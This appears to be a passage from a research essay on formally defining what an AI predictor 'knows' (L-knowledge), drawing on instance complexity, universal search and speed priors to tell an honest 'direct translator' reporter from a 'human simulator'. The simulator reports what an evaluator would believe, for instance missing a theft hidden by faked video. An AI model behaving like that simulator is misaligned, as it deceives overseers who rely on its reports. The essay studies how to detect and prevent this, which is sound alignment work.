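Training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, a generalisation of the human simulator. The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the vault's two reporters, since the true answer and the evaluator's answer both earn full marks in training. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, which differs from the truth only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

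"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, since such training may still produce an honest agent but cannot guarantee one. The result also does not apply to methods that examine the agent's internal computation or prefer short and fast reporters, because they are not indifferent in the sense the last assumption requires. But a preference can also lead to the wrong choice, as it did in the Game of Life example.

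An honest agent and a simulator may have the same beliefs, so no definition of knowledge can distinguish them by what they know. A definition can only specify what an honest agent ought to report. Friedl and colleagues simplify by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. L-knowledge gives an answer in some of these cases. For example, a predictor that represents only positions in space has no variable for "in the vault", but it can still know that the diamond is there if a short, fast decoder can work this out from the positions.

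## In which states the program must be correct

Allowing a decoder to abstain permits the trick that worried Demski, a decoder that answers only in one situation it recognises. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond tonight, and the predictor's state determines that fact. Someone who knows about the theft can write a program that compares its input with tonight's state, answers "gone" if they match and abstains otherwise. The program is right in the only state where it answers, so it is a correct decoder, and the predictor has L-knowledge of the theft at some limit.

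This program costs more than the constant answers that the correctness condition excludes, because it must contain enough information to recognise tonight's state. Let $R(w)$ be the Levin complexity of recognising the state in situation $w$. This is the smallest sum of length and log running time among programs that accept $s(w)$ and reject every other state that occurs in $W$. Turning such a program into a decoder takes a small number $c$ of extra bits, to store the answer and produce the two outputs. For any question $X$ that the state settles, the L-score in $w$ therefore has a ceiling:

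$$\text{L-score}(X, w) \le R(w) + c.$$

The ceiling is the same for all such questions, however hard they are to work out, because the program stores the answer and never works it out. (Hudson's stricter version, in which a program must answer in every state, allows the trick only as a table that covers all the states at once.)

The ceiling can be surprisingly low. A program does not have to store the whole state to recognise it. It can treat the state as one huge whole number, divide by a stored prime and compare the remainder with a stored remainder. Suppose the billion-year machine holds $2^{22}$ bits of data, about half a million characters, and that the data could belong to any of 1,024 books. A wrong book passes the test only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. Such a difference has at most $2^{22}/32 = 2^{17}$ prime factors above $2^{32}$, so the 1,023 wrong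 books spoil fewer than $2^{27}$ primes, or about 134 million. There are about 190 million primes between $2^{32}$ and $2^{33}$, so at least one of them singles out the right book. The prime and the remainder take 33 bits each. If the rest of the program takes 50 bits and the division takes 32 steps per bit of data, the total is

$$66 + 50 + \log_2(2^{22} \times 2^5) = 143.$$

The machine's own slow procedure had a total of about 185, so at a limit of 150 the machine seemed not to know whether the last word of the book is "home". With only 1,024 possible books it does know, and no program has to run for a billion years. With $2^{20}$ possible books, about a million, the same method needs a 43-bit prime and a 43-bit remainder, which brings its total to 163, above the limit. The upper bound on the total therefore depends on how many other states the program has to rule out. Fortnow reports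 a general theorem of this kind: if a fast program can tell which strings belong to a set, then the length of program needed to recognise one member is at most about twice the logarithm of the number of members of the same length, plus a multiple of the logarithm of that length.

Demski accepts the excess as harmless, as he did at level 3, but it is harder to accept in an account of knowledge. One could require a decoder to produce an answer in some minimum share of situations, which would exclude programs written for a single night. But if fires are rarer than that minimum, this requirement would also exclude a smoke detector's record of fires, which looks like a clear case of knowledge.

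### Removing the limit

If $L$ can be arbitrarily large, the single-situation program makes L-knowledge the same as possible-worlds knowledge. This follows from the two definitions, provided that every state is a finite bit string.

- Suppose $X$ has the same value in every situation where the agent's state is $s(w)$. The program that answers $X(w)$ on the input $s(w)$ and abstains on all other inputs is then never wrong. Its length and running time are finite, so their total is below some $L$.
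- Suppose instead that $X$ is true in one situation with the state $s(w)$ and false in another. As in the two power cuts, no correct decoder can then answer in $w$, however long or slow it is.

Therefore

$$\text{the agent has L-knowledge of } X \text{ in } w \text{ for some } L \iff X(w') = X(w) \text{ whenever } s(w') = s(w).$$

The right-hand side is possible-worlds knowledge of whether $X$ holds, meaning that the agent either knows that $X$ is true or knows that it is false. A finite limit on $L$ can only remove facts from this knowledge, and every removed fact returns once the limit exceeds $R(w) + c$.

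The length limit at which everything counts as known again may be very large. There are fewer than $2^L$ programs shorter than $L$ bits, and each can single out at most one state. If $W$ contains far more than $2^{150}$ states, then for nearly all of them no program shorter than 150 bits singles out the state, and a decoder within that limit has to rely on some feature that many states share.

### Instance complexity

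A definition with the same structure has existed in complexity theory since 1986. Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, wanted to measure how hard a single input to a problem is. Running time alone cannot show this, because any algorithm can carry a table of answers for finitely many inputs and look them up at once. They therefore measured the length of the program and fixed the time it may take. For a set $A$ of strings and a time limit $t$, the instance complexity of a string $x$ is

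$$ic^t(x:A) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : p \text{ is never wrong about } A,\ p \text{ decides } x,\ p \text{ takes at most } t(|y|) \text{ steps on every } y\}.$$

For each string, the program outputs "in $A$", "not in $A$" or "don't know". This gives a definition of knowledge if $x$ is the agent's state and $A$ is the set of states in which some fact holds. For example, an agent might store a list of conditions for a guards' rota, and the question is whether any rota can meet them all. The agent's instance complexity in a given state is the length of the shortest program that correctly answers this question for the stored list, stays within the time limit and is never wrong about any other list.

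Instance complexity differs from L-knowledge in two ways. It excludes any program that exceeds the time limit, rather than trading time against length. It also requires correctness on all strings, while L-knowledge requires it only on $W$, which may be smaller. Demski left open whether a decoder must be fast in all situations or only in the actual one, and the literature on instance complexity suggests that this matters little. In *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan require speed only on $x$ and note that this changes the measure by at most a constant number of bits and the time limit by a logarithmic factor. The difference is small because a program can include a clock and abstain when its time runs out.

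Instance complexity has the same kind of ceiling as the L-score. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within the time limit $t$. Ko and colleagues prove that, for a slightly larger time limit $t'$,

$$ic^{t'}(x:A) \le K^t(x) + c.$$

The program used in the proof contains the answer for $x$ and the shortest program that prints $x$. Given an input, it prints $x$, compares it with the input, and answers only if they match. An agent whose state has a short description can therefore know, with a short program, every fact that its state determines. For example, if the agent's state were a million zeros, a short decoder could recognise it and supply the answer to any question.

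Ko and colleagues also proved that a set $A$ is in P, meaning that one program decides every input in polynomial time, if and only if there are a polynomial $t$ and a constant $c$ with

$$ic^t(x:A) \le c \quad \text{for all } x.$$

If $A$ is in P, the program that decides it works for every $x$. For the converse, suppose that for every $x$ some fast program of at most $c$ bits answers on $x$ and is never wrong on any input. There are only finitely many programs of that length, so a single program can run all the fast, never-wrong ones on its input in turn. At least one of them will answer, so the combined program is fast and never abstains.

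If in every possible state some decoder of limited length correctly answers a question quickly, then one fast decoder correctly answers it in all states. Demski's version, which lets the decoder vary with the state, and Hudson's, which requires one decoder for all states, therefore agree about such a question in the long run. They can still differ hugely for an agent of a given size. If $c$ is 100, there may be close to $2^{101}$ decoders to combine, and the combined decoder could be far too long to write down. The proof does not identify which decoders to discard.

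A related result does provide a way to discard incorrect programs. Ko and colleagues show that if the decoders for satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, need to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the state's length, then P = NP. Their procedure lists all programs up to the permitted length, which are polynomially many, and runs them on the conditions. If their outputs agree, the shared answer is right, because at least one program is a correct decoder. If they disagree, the procedure fixes one variable, first as true and then as false, and runs the programs on the two simpler sets of conditions. The original set is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the simpler sets is, so comparing the outputs exposes at least one program as wrong. The procedure deletes that program and repeats. Each disagreement removes a program, so the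 procedure finishes in polynomial time.

The proof matters for knowledge because it starts from a list of untrustworthy decoders and doesn't require anyone to know in advance which are correct. It requires only that the list include a correct one and that the question break down into simpler questions of the same kind. If P ≠ NP, the rota question must therefore have states in which the measured difficulty of decoding the agent's knowledge exceeds any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the state's length. Questions about a diamond do not obviously break down in this way.

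### States in which only a stored answer will do

For a question that no single fast decoder can answer everywhere, one would like to know how bad the worst states are. Ko and colleagues conjectured that they are as bad as possible. On their instance complexity conjecture, every decidable problem outside P has infinitely many inputs for which

$$ic^t(x:A) \ge K^{t'}(x) - c.$$

The conjecture has several versions, which treat the time limits $t$ and $t'$ differently. On such an input, no program that is never wrong does much better than one that recognises the input and gives a stored answer. In terms of an agent's knowledge, the conjecture is that if no fast decoder gives the correct answer in all states, then in infinitely many states the agent knows the answer only in the sense that the single-situation program can produce it.

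Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved the conjecture for problems that are complete for exponential time, the hardest problems solvable within such a limit. Call a string patternless if no program more than ten bits shorter than the string prints it within a certain generous time. Suppose a fast decoder $p$ is never wrong about which strings are patternless, and that it answers "patternless" for some string more than $d$ bits longer than $p$. Then a program containing only $p$, the number $d$ and a few instructions can print the first such string. If $d$ is large, this program is more than ten bits shorter than the string, so the string is not patternless and $p$ was wrong about it. A correct decoder can therefore recognise a patternless state only if the decoder is nearly as long as the state.

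Suppose an agent's state is a patternless string of a million bits. The state determines that the string is patternless, so the agent has possible-worlds knowledge of this fact, but every fast, correct decoder that gives an answer in this state is roughly a million bits long. This case is typical, since more than 99.9% of million-bit strings are patternless in this sense.

Without time limits, the conjecture turned out to be false. That version concerned sets for which a search can eventually confirm every "yes" but for which no program can decide every case. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, constructed such a set with

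$$ic(x:A) \le \log C(x) + c \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $C(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, with no limit on time. In his construction a small group of programs covers a much larger number of strings by taking turns, much as the digits of a binary counter do, so that two programs can take care of three strings. Kummer also proved that this is nearly the least possible: if the instance complexity is at most $\log C(x) - 1$ for all but finitely many $x$, then some program decides the whole set.

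For a state that takes a million bits to describe, the logarithm is only about 20. There can be a question that no single decoder answers correctly in every state, even with unlimited time, although in each state some decoder of about 20 bits plus a constant does. Low scores in every state are therefore not evidence that one reporter could answer the question everywhere. This does not happen with every undecidable question. Buhrman and Orponen proved the conjecture without time limits for complete sets, the hardest of this kind, and Kummer extended their result to a broader notion of completeness.

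More has been proved about the version with time limits. Fortnow and Kummer (1996), in *On Resource-Bounded Instance Complexity*, proved it for all natural NP-hard problems outside P. If P ≠ NP, the rota question therefore has infinitely many states in which a program that stores the answer is nearly the shortest that knows it. They also proved the conjecture in full generality when the limit is polynomial memory or exponential time. For polynomial time in general, they showed that the conjecture holds with some oracles and fails with others, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that every program may consult. No proof method that works with every oracle can therefore settle it.

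Most states can even be hard. Lutz and colleagues proved that almost every problem solvable in exponential time has instance complexity close to the ceiling on all but finitely many inputs, where "close" can mean within one per cent. Yet they found that every problem that is hard for exponential time also has a large set of unusually easy inputs, with instance complexity below a fixed constant. An agent may therefore know the answer to a very hard question with a short program in a large family of states, but elsewhere only by storing the answer, a difference that an average score would hide.

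The computer on which the decoder runs can also affect which states are easy. *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) uses instance complexity to define "queasy" inputs, for which the shortest suitable quantum program is significantly shorter than the shortest ordinary one. It also proves that satisfiability has such inputs. If the decoder may run on a quantum computer, an agent in a queasy state would know the answer at a lower limit on program length.

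These theorems all concern strings of unlimited length, and most allow an unspecified constant, so they do not give the score of any particular predictor. Fortnow and Kummer proved that instance complexity, unlike Levin complexity, is not computable. Knowledge is hard to measure in practice because one must show that a program is never wrong on any other input, and testing cannot show this for infinitely many inputs. If there are finitely many states, with a known answer and a time limit in each, one could in principle check every short program.

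### Occasional errors and frequent abstentions

Demski mentions a relaxed version of his definition, "p,L-knowledge", which would require a decoder to be right only, say, 95% of the time, but he does not develop it. To define it, one first needs a probability distribution over the situations in $W$. A decoder $p$ then has reliability of at least $q$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,b_p(s(w')) = X(w') \;\big|\; a_p(s(w')) = 1\,\big] \ge q,$$

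where $w'$ is a situation drawn from the distribution. The condition counts only situations in which the decoder answers. Otherwise a decoder could abstain in 96% of situations, give wrong answers in the remaining 4% and still have an overall error rate below 5%. One also has to require a correct answer in the actual situation, or the agent could "know" falsehoods.

Under the relaxed standard, constant answers count as knowledge again. If the diamond is safe on 99% of nights, a program that always answers "safe" is 99% reliable, so both the predictor and a brick count as knowing that the diamond is safe on every night when it is. Raising $q$ to 99.9% would not rule out the constant answer "patternless" for strings, since more than 99.9% of strings are patternless. In that case, a decoder that is rarely wrong needs only a few bits, while one that is never wrong needs almost as many bits as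 the state.

Research on average-case complexity draws the same distinction. The University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), lecture notes on computational complexity, illustrates it with a random network of $n$ people where any two know each other with probability one half. If $n$ is large, the network almost certainly contains a group of $\log n$ people who all know one another. A program meant to decide whether such a group exists can therefore output "yes" without reading the network and be right more than 99% of the time.

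For slightly smaller groups, of $0.99 \log n$ people, there is also a fast method that never errs. It picks a person, keeps only that person's acquaintances, picks one of those, and so on. Each step removes about half of those left, so the method usually gathers about $\log n$ people before it runs out. It answers "yes" if it has found a large enough group and "I don't know" otherwise. For groups of between $1.01 \log n$ and $1.99 \log n$ people, the notes report no known fast method that never errs and rarely abstains, although answering "yes" is still nearly always right. It seems natural to say that somebody who has found a group knows that it exists, while somebody who relies on the odds knows only that it very probably does.

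Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that a decoder that never errs but sometimes answers "don't know" can easily be turned into one that always answers but sometimes errs, by replacing every "don't know" with an arbitrary answer. If the decoder abstains in 10% of situations and flips a coin there instead, it will be wrong in about 5%. The reverse is much harder because the decoder has to detect its own errors, and *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) warns that knowing when to say "don't know" may be difficult. If the set of situations is finite, one could add a list of exceptions. A decoder that is wrong about 50 books out of 1,024 could recognise each of them by a 33-bit prime and a 33-bit remainder, but the list would take up to 3,300 bits, over twenty times the 150-bit limit in the earlier example.

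Complexity theorists do not yet know whether decoders for typical states guarantee decoders for all states, even under a generous assumption. Suppose every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family that includes all of NP, has a fast method that never errs and rarely abstains, for every distribution of inputs that a fast program can generate. Whether every problem in the family must then have a fast method that works on all inputs is still an open question. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that it is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit.

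Decoders that are never wrong also combine better than decoders that are sometimes wrong. If one decoder is never wrong about the diamond and another is never wrong about the guard, a program that runs both is never wrong about the pair, though it abstains whenever either decoder does. If an agent knows ten independent facts, each with 95% reliability, all ten answers are right about 60% of the time, so the agent could know each fact under the relaxed definition without knowing all ten together.

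The strongest reason to prefer abstentions in the vault is that the system chooses its plans by how good the video looks. Suppose that out of 100,000 random plans, 100 lead to a theft hidden by a faked video. A decoder that reports whatever the video shows is wrong on 0.1% of these plans. If the system considers only plans with a flawless video, and these are the 100 fakes and 900 plans with genuine videos, the same decoder is wrong on 10%. A decoder that detects the fakes and abstains on them would abstain on 0.1% of the random plans and 10% of the selected ones, but it would never be wrong in either group. A decoder that is never wrong in $W$ stays that way under every distribution over $W$, whereas a measured error rate holds only for the distribution used to measure it.

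A rule against all errors also has a drawback. If a camera and its backup fail together once in a billion nights and leave a normal record, then under this rule the predictor never knows what the camera appears to show. The definition can either tolerate a small error rate or exclude such nights from $W$. Tolerating errors allows different decoders to be wrong in different states, while a smaller $W$ makes the same exceptions for every decoder. Someone worried about faked videos should prefer the smaller $W$, because the errors a decoder is allowed may be exactly the cases where the video is fake.

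### Which states count

Changing $W$ can change whether an agent knows a fact, even if the agent, the fact and the limit stay the same. Suppose the predictor's state records what the video shows and whether anything covers the lens.

| Situation | Video shows | Lens | Is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | diamond | clear | yes |
| Open theft | empty stand | clear | no |
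| Theft behind a picture | diamond | covered | no |
| Theft with a forged memory | diamond | clear | no |

In the last situation, the thief has a device that rewrites the predictor's memory to match a quiet night exactly. Suppose no such device exists, and that training included only quiet nights and open thefts. Suppose also that the lowest total is 30 for a decoder that reads only the video and 50 for one that also checks the lens. The limit is 40, and the actual situation is the quiet night.

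| Situations in $W$ | Cheapest correct decoder that answers on the quiet night | Does the predictor know the diamond is there? |
|---|---|---|
| Those in training: quiet night, open theft | reads the video (30) | yes |
| Those that could happen: also theft behind a picture | reads the video and the lens record (50) | no, but it would at a limit of 60 |
| Those one can conceive: also theft with a forged memory | none | no, at any limit |

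The quiet night is the same in every row. Each situation added to $W$ is one more in which a decoder could be wrong, so enlarging $W$ can raise an L-score but never lower it.

Instance complexity requires the program to be correct on every possible input. This works for mathematical problems, where every string is either in the set or not, but it suits a trained network poorly because most strings of the right length are not traces of any run. Each value in a trace follows from earlier ones, so changing a single value usually produces a string that the network could never generate. For such a string, there is no fact about where the diamond is. One could require decoders to abstain on these strings, but they would then have to check the predictor's computation before answering, which would needlessly add to their totals.

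Requiring the program to be correct in every conceivable situation, as in the last row, leads to scepticism. For any record of the outside world, one can imagine a forger producing the same record when the facts were different, so the agent would know nothing about the outside world at any limit.

A training distribution has the advantage that people can actually list its situations and often check the answers. But in the first row the decoder that reads the video is the human simulator, and it counts as correct because training contains no misleading video. A definition based only on the training situations therefore cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator, which is the same failure that Christiano and colleagues found in training itself. A finite sample also lowers the ceiling. With a million training nights and traces of $2^{40}$ bits, a 61-bit prime is enough to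 single out any night. If the division takes 64 steps per bit, the total is about

$$122 + 50 + 46 = 218.$$

If the limit exceeds that by at least the few bits needed to store the answer, the predictor would know every fact that its trace determines on any of those nights, including facts that would take a billion years to derive.

The situations that could really happen seem the best choice, and people usually mean these when they say that somebody could not have been wrong. In a system of communicating computers, the protocol determines these situations, so Halpern and colleagues could take the set of runs as given. For the vault, the predictor's program determines which trace follows from each input, but not which events in the world can accompany that input. Whether anybody could build a memory forger depends on thieves and technology, so two people who agree on every detail of the predictor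 may disagree about this, and therefore about what the predictor knows.

Some conclusions hold despite this disagreement. If an agent has L-knowledge with a large $W$, it also has it with any subset of $W$ that contains the actual situation, because the same decoder is still correct there. If it lacks L-knowledge even when $W$ contains only the training situations, it will still lack it when more situations are added. People who want to show that a predictor knows about a theft should therefore test their decoder in as many kinds of situation as possible, including faked videos, while those who want to show that it does not know should require the decoder to be correct in as few as possible.

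## How running time should be charged

L-knowledge treats doubling a program's running time as equivalent to adding one bit to its length. A different rate could change whether an agent knows a fact, even if the situations in which a decoder must be correct stayed the same. Using the logarithm of running time suits someone who has to search for a program and can recognise a good one, but it is much less suitable for someone who has to run a decoder or cannot check its answers.

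### Finding a program by universal search

The logarithm comes from the blind search described earlier, known as universal search. Levin recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov's work on complexity gave him the idea. Levin noticed that a construction similar to Kolmogorov's solves every search problem as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. In a search problem, one can quickly check any proposed solution. Factoring a large number is an example, because one can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

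One version of the search proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ shorter than $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps and checks its output. Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in $2^5 = 32$ steps. It first gets enough time in phase 15, since $2^{15-10} = 2^5$. If no program is the beginning of another, the programs run for at most $2^i$ steps in total in phase $i$, so the first 15 phases together take fewer than $2^{16}$. For a program of length $K$ and running time $T$, the search again takes about $2^{K+\log T}$ steps. Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the time for checking the program's output has to be added to $T$, so the search works well only when checking is fast.

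Fortnow concludes that if any fast factoring method exists, universal search is already one, even if nobody knows which method it will find. He adds that the constant factor will usually make this "no more than a theoretical oddity". For a 1,000-bit program, the factor is $2^{1000}$.

For problems with a quick check, $L$ therefore limits the time needed to find a program as well as the time needed to run it. If $L$ is at most 60, a thousand computers that each take a billion steps a second would finish the search in about two weeks. If people could check decoders, this would answer Demski's worry, at least for small $L$, that a correct decoder may be easy to run but hard to find.

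*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that when answers can be checked, one could list candidates until one passes, though the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the solution. For "Is the diamond in the vault?" the list has only two entries, and the difficulty is telling which is right. Searching for a decoder requires an even stronger check, because a decoder has to be right in every situation in $W$.

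Suppose people test candidate decoders on 10,000 nights for which they know the answer. If the human simulator has a total of 80 and the direct translator a total of 100, the search reaches the simulator about a million times sooner. The simulator passes the test, so the search stops there. If it continued, it would eventually find the translator too, but both programs match all 10,000 answers, so the test can't distinguish them. The translator's low total guarantees only that the search can list it among the programs that pass.

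Hutter's method avoids checking each output by searching through all formal proofs for one that a program is correct and runs within a stated time. For large enough inputs, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided that program's time bound is quick to compute. There is also an added time that doubles with every extra bit of the proof. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) calls a problem "well-defined" only if such proofs are possible, and Hutter says that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. To prove that a decoder is right about the diamond, somebody would need a formal model of the vault, the predictor and everything in $W$ that affects them, as well as a formal statement of what counts as "the diamond". Supplying this model and statement is much of the translation problem.

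### The price of an encrypted book

Demski meant L-knowledge to exclude an encrypted book. Whether it does depends on how the total grows when the key is missing. Suppose again that the question is whether the book's last word is "home", and that a 100-bit decoder answers it from plain text. Decryption needs another 300 bits of instructions, a 128-bit key, and 32 steps per character, or $2^{24}$ steps for the whole book.

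If the key is in the machine's memory, the decoder reads it and decrypts the book. If the key is missing but is the same in every situation in $W$, the decoder can contain it, which adds 128 bits to its length. If the key is missing and varies from one situation to another, the decoder can try all $2^{128}$ keys and recognise the right one with a very short test. For example, a common code for English text uses eight bits per character, and the first bit is always 0, so the decoder can check the first bit of each of 256 characters. After decryption with a wrong key, each character passes about half the time, so all 256 pass with a probability of about $2^{-256}$. If two keys pass, the decoder abstains, so it is never wrong.

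| Where the key is | What the decoder does | Length in bits | Log₂ of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the machine's memory | reads the key and decrypts | 400 | 24 | 424 |
| Missing, always the same | contains the key | 528 | 24 | 552 |
| Missing, varies | tries every key on 256 characters | 420 | 141 | 561 |

The missing key adds 128 to the total in one case and 137 in the other. The totals are almost equal, but the decoders are useless for different reasons. Someone without the key couldn't write the decoder that contains it, which runs in a sixtieth of a second. They could write the decoder that tries every key, but it would run for almost $10^{26}$ years.

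A limit of 500 would exclude both and still count the machine with the key in memory as knowing the answer. But the limit has to fall in a gap of 128 bits, the length of sixteen characters of program text. An unencrypted record in an unfamiliar format would also fail at this limit if the rules of the format took 500 bits to write down, so the measure penalises an awkward format in the same way as a secret key.

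The billion-year machine causes a worse problem. Its total is about 185, so any limit $L$ high enough to include the cipher machine with its key in memory also includes the billion-year machine. No value of $L$ gives the intuitive answer for both.

Encryption may not even raise the total if $W$ is small. With one fixed key and 1,024 possible books, there are only 1,024 possible ciphertexts. The program that recognised a single book by dividing by a prime works equally well on ciphertext without decrypting it, with a total of about 143.

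### Other ways to charge for time

In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues consider how to search for programs when one has a reason to prefer short programs to fast ones, or the reverse. One of their alternatives favours speed by replacing the length with a root of the length, such as the square root. Eric Allender's charge adds the whole running time instead of its logarithm. A hard limit rejects any program that takes too long. The table applies these charges to the decoders for the book, with a hard limit of $2^{40}$ steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

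| Decoder | Length + log time | √Length + log time | Length + time | Within the hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 119 | 29 | $5 \times 10^{5}$ | yes |
| Cipher, key in memory | 424 | 44 | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | yes |
| Cipher, key in decoder | 552 | 47 | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | yes |
| Billion-year machine | 185 | 95 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | no |
| Cipher, every key tried | 561 | 161 | $3 \times 10^{42}$ | no |

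Unlike Levin's charge, the three alternatives all separate the fast decoders from the slow ones, but they do little or nothing to exclude a key hidden in the decoder. When the whole running time counts, the key's 128 bits are a negligible part of a total of 17 million. This charge also favors decoders that store answers, since adding a million bits to the program lowers the total if it saves more than a million steps.

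Separate limits on length and running time classify all five decoders in the intuitive way. If a decoder may have at most 450 bits and take at most $2^{40}$ steps, only the plain-text machine and the cipher machine with its key in memory know the answer. This seems a better definition than a single total for describing what somebody could feasibly read from a state. However, it requires choosing two numbers instead of one, and a decoder just over the time limit fails however short it is. The hidden key also fails by only 78 bits.

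Levin's charge still has an advantage for searching. Sun and colleagues show that under his charge, the time to find a given program is proportional to the program's running time $\tau$, while under a charge that strongly emphasizes speed, it can be proportional to at least $\tau^2$. A charge for length alone makes a search impossible, because if the first program never halts, the search never tries another.

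One could also measure a decoder's time against the agent's own. A large model leaves a longer trace than a small one, so even a simple decoder may take longer to read it, and an absolute limit counts this against the large model. If the agent takes $T_A$ steps, a relative charge would require

$$\ell(p) + \log\frac{T}{T_A} < L, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad \ell(p) + \log T < L + \log T_A.$$

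For a single agent, this only changes the limit. When agents are compared, it gives a higher limit to those that compute for longer, even if they waste the time. The billion-year machine could raise its limit by 85 bits by running an empty loop for a billion years before anyone asked it about the book.

### What an observer can learn in limited time

A hard time limit is also the basis of a recent measure of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted to measure how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider programs that can assign a probability $P(X)$ to any possible data set $X$ within $T$ steps, and they choose the program that minimises

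$$\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. When the sum of the two terms is smallest, the program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every series the same probability.

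A pseudorandom generator shows how entropy for a time-limited observer differs from Levin complexity. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 128 bits into a million, the string's Levin complexity is not much more than 128, because a short program containing the seed can print it quickly. Finzi and colleagues prove that, as seeds get longer, such strings have nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. The observer must choose a program before the seed is drawn, so the program cannot contain the seed.

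The book whose key varies is in the same position, since its text looks random to an observer with too little time to try every key. But if one key encrypts all the data, the best program contains that key, because adding its 128 bits saves hundreds of thousands of bits of entropy. By this measure the observer can learn to read the book, although no practical method would find the key. Finzi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could consider only models that a particular training procedure can reach. A similar restriction on decoders would deal with hidden keys directly, but whether an agent knew a fact would then depend on how people train decoders.

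The measure closest to L-knowledge is conditional epiplexity, in which the program receives one set of data and predicts another. Suppose it receives the vault predictor's states and has to predict whether the diamond is there, which it is on half of the nights. Guessing takes one bit per night, while a 400-bit decoder that is always right needs no further bits. Over 300 nights, guessing takes fewer bits and there is almost nothing to learn. Over 1,000 nights, the decoder takes fewer. An error adds bits instead of disqualifying the decoder, and giving 99% to the wrong answer adds about 6.6 bits. This makes the measure more tolerant of errors than L-knowledge, but it describes a whole set of nights and cannot show whether the predictor knows where the diamond is tonight.

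Epiplexity can at least be estimated. Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and measure the area under its loss curve above the final loss. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither this estimator nor a more rigorous one gives the easily computed signal on each batch of data that training a network directly would require. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to what an agent's internal state encodes about its environment. The paper's ideal version is the mutual information between the two, which is how much the state reduces uncertainty about the environment. That version ignores how much computation decoding takes, so by itself it would rate the billion-year machine as knowing the book as well as the plain-text machine does.

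### Time penalties on reporters

Before Demski proposed L-knowledge, Christiano and colleagues had considered penalising slow reporters in training. In their example, the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities). To answer even one question, the human simulator must use the person's whole network to work out what they would infer from the video. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, so it seems it should be faster.

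As in the Game of Life example, a large enough predictor, such as one whose network has $10^{13}$ variables, can still make the translator slower than the simulator if the inferences in training are easy enough for the simulator to make perfectly. Harder training problems might help, because a simulator that cannot make every inference would benefit from the predictor's work. But they have to be the right kind of problem, since both reporters could fail to decipher an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues still thought this approach was much more promising than the ones they had already rejected.

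They also tried charging a reporter for the part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips much later in the video. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the simulator has to wait to see whether a person will notice. But if the robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and steals it afterwards, the simulator can tell what people will believe before the predictor has worked out whether the theft takes place, so the charge favours the wrong answer.

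Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was more sceptical of time penalties in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A strong enough penalty on running time selects a lookup table of the training answers, so one has to penalise length as well, and the translator may then be rejected for being too long. Hubinger also gives an example of fast programs that generalise badly. If balls in a box collide only with their neighbours during training, a program saves time by checking only neighbours, but it fails once the balls start to mix.

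With Levin's charge, program length nearly always decides which program has the lower total. A computer that takes a billion steps a second for the age of the universe takes about $2^{89}$ steps, which adds only about 89 bits to the total. If the translator is 1,000 bits longer than a simulator that such a computer can run, its total will be higher however fast it is.

The result also depends on what counts as time. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates. Combining $10^{13}$ values in pairs takes about $10^{13}$ gates but only 44 layers, so a translator may be large but shallow. A later review, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, notes that the case for the translator depends on such details. Hubinger liked circuit size because it penalises length and time together, without requiring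 a choice of how to weigh one against the other, but he had no argument that its particular weighting would favour the translator.

Hubinger and Kate Woolverton then proposed giving a reporter credit for how much of the predictor it needs. They take the size of the reporter's circuit and subtract the size of the smallest predictor with which it would still answer the training questions correctly. Suppose the predictor has a million gates, of which 200,000 model humans. The translator has 900,000 gates and needs the whole predictor, so its score is −100,000. The simulator has 400,000 gates and needs only the model of humans, so its score is 200,000. The translator is chosen because its score is lower, although the simulator is less than half as large. The credit is at most the size of the predictor, so a translator much larger than the predictor may still score higher than the simulator.

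Applying any of these penalties to neural networks takes extra work. A standard network of fixed size performs the same number of operations whatever its parameters are, so training does not automatically favour faster methods of answering.

### Choosing the limit

Even with the charge settled, someone has to choose $L$. One could set it between a clear case of knowledge and a clear case of ignorance, as with 424 and 552 for the encrypted book. But changing the reference machine may eliminate that gap, mainly because of the interpreter's length. A thousandfold slowdown from the interpreter adds only 10 to the total.

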